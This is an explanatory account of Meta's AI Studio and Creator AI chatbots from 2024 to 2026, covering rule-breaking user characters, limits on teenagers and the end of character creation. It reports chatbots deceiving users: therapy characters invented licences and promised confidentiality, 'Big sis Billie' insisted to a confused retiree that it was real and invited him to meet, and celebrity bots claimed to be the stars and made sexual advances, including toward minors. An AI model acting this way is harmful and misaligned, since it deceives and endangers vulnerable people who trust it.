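In a YouTube interview quoted by Fast Company, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg argued that Creator AI could help creators handle their incoming direct messages, which he said were among Instagram's fastest-growing features. He added that many fans never write because they expect no answer. Angel Barclay similarly said he made What Lens Bro because followers constantly asked him which camera gear to buy. Gizmodo agreed that an assistant could be useful to influencers who get the same question hundreds of times.

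Some creators were already paying outside agencies, or chatbot companies such as School of Bots, to help with their messages. Their followers may have been reading automated replies without knowing it, so a labelled bot would be an improvement.

Creator AI also ended the confusion over the celebrity characters' names, because an AI like Benson's used its creator's own name. But Heath recalled that Meta had used invented names in 2023 because it worried that AI versions of celebrities would say problematic things on their behalf. Meta had not solved that problem by July 2024. Heath thought such remarks were "still bound to happen" whatever controls a creator used, and Tech.co also warned that the bots could say things their owners wouldn't.

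Several reporters objected that Meta had left it to creators to prevent problems. 9to5Mac's *AI Studio lets Instagram users create AI versions of themselves* joked that each creator would need a rule for every conspiracy theory and divisive topic. This was an exaggeration, because Meta's own filters applied regardless of what the creator wrote. The article also took its examples from the Handbook, which covers AI characters and sends people who want a Creator AI to a different help page. But Creator AI also relied on a list of topics, and nobody can list every bad question in advance.

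BGR raised the issue of privacy, reporting that the word "privacy" never appears in the Handbook. That is true of the visible text, but the passage on memory commands links to Meta's privacy guide for generative AI. The rules also weren't always easy to find. McKay reported in *Meta's AI Studio and Our Evolving Relationship with Technology* that the link to the content policies was broken.

The hands-on tests gave mixed results. A style chatbot correctly told Fast Company's reporter that the influencer Emma Chamberlain's shoes were Prada, but called the loafers boots. The first AI character Instagram recommended to Gizmodo's reporter was "Gay Bestie", which the reporter found full of stereotypes. Asked what to wear, it suggested a sleek black jumpsuit or a red dress, advice any chatbot might have given. These are single chats and can't establish an error rate. "Gay Bestie" is still evidence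 about the review queue, because Instagram was recommending the character to strangers in launch week.

Creative Bloq's *Zuckerberg and Huang* (2024) also expressed doubt that most people wanted AI characters. Fast Company saw a use for them in answering shopping questions but thought that promising fans a deeper connection was the wrong way to sell them. Zuckerberg himself had said in June, according to ForkLog, that Meta didn't yet know which kinds of AI would be most engaging and trustworthy to people.

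Ordinary users' reactions are less well documented. RouteNote found "a lot of fair criticism and concerns" under posts by Instagram's creators account and by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, but quoted none of it. Alfaro's article cited the comment "This is so stupid" as a sign of a lukewarm reception for AI Studio. But that comment, which got more than 12,700 likes, was about Billie, a celebrity character from a product that Meta was about to scrap, and Maheshwari and Isaac had already reported it in April.

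Journalists raised the questions about attachment and trust. McKay, who edits the AI news site Maginative, asked whether children who grow up chatting with AI versions of their favourite creators will be able to tell those chats from real relationships. He also asked what a brand is paying for when an AI handles much of an influencer's contact with fans. Fast Company's reporter questioned whether fans should expect constant access to influencers. None of these launch reports quoted a psychologist or a researcher who studies how people respond to chatbots. The most prominent outside endorsement came from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that run such chatbots. He told Zuckerberg on stage that he was "super excited" about Creator AI, Entrepreneur (2024) reported.

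## Violations, limits on teenagers and the end of character creation (January 2025 to August 2026)

In January 2025, NBC News searched Meta's apps for characters that Meta's rules forbade and found two dozen, all built by users. According to ARPU, they included Jesus Christ, Muhammad, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Justin Bieber, Harry Potter, Elsa from *Frozen* and Adolf Hitler. Together, they broke nearly every rule about whom a character could imitate.

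Many of the makers had slightly misspelled a name and picked an image that only loosely resembled the person. "Taylor Swif", for example, had a brunette woman with a guitar as its avatar. Software that looks for exact names would miss that spelling, which may be how the character got through review. But its opening message said "I'm Taylor Swift", so a reviewer who opened the chat would have seen the problem. Another character was named "Jesus Christ", with no misspelling, and introduced itself as the Son of God.

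These characters broke the rules before anyone had messaged them, so a review could have caught them even though it can't predict everything a chatbot will write later. "Taylor Swif" had exchanged just over 2,000 messages with Instagram users, while "Jes", which had a picture of Jesus and wrote only in Spanish, had exchanged more than 644,000. A few devoted users can produce a lot of messages, but Meta could still have found "Jes" by checking its busiest characters.

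Meta removed the characters that NBC News had pointed out and said it was improving its detection, but other characters depicting the same figures stayed up. Futurism objected that deleting chatbots after journalists find them is not very reassuring, which seems fair. NBC News was searching for violations, though, so its two dozen examples can't show what share of all characters broke the rules or how many Meta's reviewers had rejected.

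Some of the criticized characters may have been within the rules. "Linda: Girl Obsessed with You" opened by telling the user it had been thinking about them all day. Linda was fictional, and none of the reported clauses clearly banned flirtatious fictional characters.

People were also angry that month about profiles that Meta had designed itself, partly because of racial stereotyping. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) covered one such bot, which compared its virtual love to the tactics of cult leaders. Meta deleted those profiles. They were a different product from the characters NBC News found, and their failings can't be blamed on the users who built characters in AI Studio.

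### Therapists with invented licences

404 Media spent weeks in early 2025 chatting with therapy characters, some built by other users and some by its own reporter. The reporter told one character she was severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed. It claimed a doctorate in psychology, board certification, more than ten years of experience and the licence number LP94372, then offered to help her verify the number. It also promised the conversation was "completely confidential", although Meta's terms allowed the company to keep and use what people told its AIs.

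Most of the therapy characters she tried gave such credentials when pressed. A maker could have written a fake licence into a character's description, but the model more likely invented most of them, because a licence number fits the rest of a therapist persona.

These characters had large audiences. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and about twenty other groups complained to regulators about therapy chatbots on Meta's apps and Character.AI. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* listed the Meta characters cited in the complaint. One called "therapy: your trusted ear, always here" had 2 million interactions, "therapist: I will help" had 1.3 million messages, and "Your virtual therapist" had 952,000. The article also reported that, in the federation's own test, a character on Meta's platform claimed a licence despite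 instructions that it had none. According to the complaint, that character was built on Character.AI, so the test shouldn't count as evidence about Meta.

The same week, four senators wrote to Meta that their staff had reproduced many of the journalists' results. They asked what Meta was doing about false credentials and about characters with childlike personas, according to a release from Senator Booker's office.

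By then, Meta had added a script that appeared when a user asked a character about being a "licensed therapist", explaining that it wasn't licensed. Characters that had nothing to do with therapy gave the same script when the phrase came up. This was clumsy, but better than leaving the answer to the persona. It may not have helped users who asked where the therapist had trained, or who never thought to ask about its credentials.

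### "I'm REAL"

The most serious case involved one of Meta's own characters rather than a user's. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a version of the 2023 Billie character that Meta had kept running after replacing Kendall Jenner's face with another. The chatbot flirted with him, suggested meeting, and gave him a New York address and a door code. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

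On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried out to catch a train. He fell near a car park and died three days later.

The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. The usual notice about AI-generated messages was at the top of the chat, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. The man, who was confused, believed the chatbot when it answered his question by claiming to be real. His daughter Julie thought he would probably have stayed at home if it hadn't made that claim.

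Four months after the man's death, Horwitz tested Billie and other Meta personas. They still proposed themselves as love interests, often suggested meeting in person, and assured him that they were real people. The death is a single case and can't show how often ordinary users are deceived. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it allowed chatbots to claim to be real people. It did say that Billie was not Jenner and did not purport to be.

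Part of the explanation was an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters disclosed in August 2025. Its more than 200 pages set out which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots, including characters. The AI Studio policies covered what users could build, and they barred a fake Taylor Swift. But Horwitz found nothing in the internal standards to stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing a meeting. The standards didn't require accurate information either.

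The standards also listed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable, along with sample dialogue. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and said that the company's policies on AI characters' replies already prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

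If Stone was right about the policies, Meta had given the people who trained its models examples that contradicted those policies. That is arguably worse than a missed violation, because contractors who followed the document carefully would have approved the wrong replies. Meta declined to release the revised document. At the time of Horwitz's report, Meta had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic role play with adults.

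### Celebrities and the parody exception

Later that month Reuters published the results of several weeks of tests on celebrity chatbots. KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, a reprint of the investigation, describes dozens of flirtatious characters with the names and faces of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others, none of whom had given permission. Users had built many of the characters, and a Meta employee had built at least three.

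The chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots based on adults produced realistic ones. A user-built character based on Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him. Stone said Meta's tools shouldn't have made the intimate pictures of adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed poor enforcement for the images of celebrities in lingerie. Reuters didn't give separate results for user-built and employee-built chatbots, so we can't tell which kind claimed to be real more often.

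The employee was a product leader in Meta's generative AI division. She had made two "parody" Swift chatbots and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, as well as invented characters such as a dominatrix and "Lisa @ The Library". Figures shown on all her chatbots, including the invented characters, added up to more than 10 million interactions, but they don't show how many people took part. Stone said she had made the chatbots for product testing, though most product tests don't involve that many interactions, and testers usually know they are taking part in a test.

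When told that the tester was single, one of her Taylor Swift chatbots asked whether he liked blonde girls and suggested they write a love story together. Meta removed her chatbots shortly after Reuters began testing them.

Stone defended the celebrity characters by saying that Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed characters that it had labelled as parodies. In January, ARPU had described a rule against depicting real people without their consent, and Futurism had described a rule against impersonating any living person. Neither mentioned an exception for parody. Meta may have added the exception after January, or both outlets may have left it out. Under a consent rule, Swift's objection would be enough to prohibit a chatbot of her, but the parody exception allows one as long as it is labelled, even if she objects.

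Reuters found that some of the characters had no parody label, so they broke the rule even by Stone's standard. The labelled ones are harder to judge, but a parody depends on the audience knowing that it is one, and a chatbot that claims to be the real singer undermines its label. Shortly before the story came out, Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, including some with the label, and Stone declined to explain why.

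Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who studies generative AI and intellectual property, doubted that such a defence would work under California law. The state's right of publicity forbids using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage without permission. The law makes exceptions for work that uses the likeness to create something entirely new, but Lemley said "that doesn't seem to be true here", because the chatbots simply used the stars' images. He was giving his opinion to a reporter, and no court had ruled on these chatbots. By his reasoning, though, a character could satisfy Meta's parody rule and still be illegal.

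Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, was more worried about safety. Stars already have stalkers, and he feared what an obsessive fan might do after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot that looks and talks like the star and claims to be her.

### Limits on teenagers

Meta restricted teenagers' access in several steps, most of them after bad publicity. On 26 April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Meta's chatbots had talked about sex with accounts registered to children. One chatbot with the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena did so with an account for a 14-year-old girl. Meta had licensed celebrity voices for its own assistant, so a user probably did not create that chatbot. A Meta spokesman called the Journal's tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but said the company had taken further measures.

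Three days later a reporter tried to open AI Studio from several accounts registered with under-18 birth dates. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that they all got an error message, while adult accounts worked normally. The blocked page was the one for making and finding characters. The test didn't cover chats that teenagers had already started or characters they could reach some other way, and Meta's later announcements make clear that teenagers could still talk to some characters.

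At the end of August, after the content standards became public, Meta announced interim limits. It would train its AIs not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers and to direct them to expert help instead. A spokesperson said in MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* that Meta was also "limiting teen access to a select group of AI characters for now". *Meta's AI characters should better protect minors*, from heise online, reported that the remaining characters focused on education and creativity. It gave "Stepmother" and "Russian Girl" as examples of the unsuitable characters that users had published.

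A limited list was a better approach than the launch rules, under which reviewers had to spot every bad character among everything users submitted. NBC News had shown that they missed some. With a short list, a character that nobody had considered was off limits to teenagers by default. The list couldn't guarantee good replies from the characters on it, which is presumably why Meta retrained the models too.

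That week Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. Its testers found that Meta's AI companions took part in discussions of self-harm, ignored requests for support and regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. Its published summary covers the assistant and the companions together, so readers can't use it to judge user-built characters on their own.

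In October, Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, set out a fuller system in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with AI characters, and could limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta was already using software to identify teenagers who had given an adult's birth date. Meta now planned to let parents switch off all one-on-one chats with characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their teenagers discussed.

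The replies were to follow a standard inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and up. In April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the film industry's trade association, Meta amended the post to explain that the association had not worked on the settings and did not endorse them.

The new parental controls were due early in 2026, starting with Instagram. Before they arrived, Meta announced on 23 January that teenagers everywhere would lose access in the coming weeks to all existing AI characters, including those on the approved list, until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birth date and anyone whom Meta's software suspected of being a teenager. These users could still use the general assistant. The promised controls would apply to the new characters, so parents never got controls for the old ones. The April amendment to the post dealt only with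 film ratings and did not announce the characters' return.

### The New Mexico tests

New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta went to trial shortly after the pause. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified as an expert witness and cited Meta's internal tests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reported that the chatbots in those tests violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time.

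The tests behind the 67% failure rate were on a product Meta hadn't released, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). User-built characters had been public since July 2024, so the figure can't measure how they behaved on Instagram. Neither NYU's summary nor Axios' headline identifies the product or mentions characters built by users, so there is no good reason to apply the figure to AI Studio. "Up to" also means that 67% was the worst result rather than an average.

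Companies run such tests to find problems before release, so a high failure rate in an unreleased product is partly a sign that the tests worked. It is still a poor result, and it suggests that Meta was having trouble getting its models to follow its content policies, which is consistent with what reporters had found in the public characters.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the case concerned misleading statements on safety, design choices that enabled child exploitation, and apps built to addict young users. The case grew out of an undercover operation on Meta's platforms. The verdict was not a ruling on AI characters.

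### No new characters

On 10 August 2026, Meta added a short notice to the top of its July 2024 launch announcement. Meta said people could no longer create AI characters or edit existing ones. Existing characters and chats would stay active, and Meta was moving them to its latest model infrastructure. It said it was making the change because it was focusing on "the next generation of experiences powered by Muse Spark", its newer AI model.

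The notice doesn't mention impersonation, therapists or teenagers. Meta's reason is plausible, since companies often drop an old product to work on a new one, and Meta had done much the same with its celebrity characters in 2024. Closing AI Studio to new characters also spared Meta the work of reviewing them, which it probably welcomed after eighteen months of bad headlines, but there is no direct evidence that safety drove the decision.

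If Florence, the nursing student's history tutor, starts recommending doses of medicine, the ban on edits prevents the student from adding an instruction telling it to stop. Meta is also replacing the underlying model, so Florence may begin to answer differently even though its description hasn't changed. The new model could make characters like Florence safer, or it could disrupt a persona that its maker had carefully tuned for the old one, and in either case the maker can't adjust the description.

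Instagram's 2026 "AI-generated profile" label doesn't help with any of this, because it marks accounts rather than chats.

Creator AI seems to have remained available. Meta's notice covers only AI characters, and in September 2026 Ramonov was still describing how creators could choose who got automatic replies. Meta had not updated its notice again by then.
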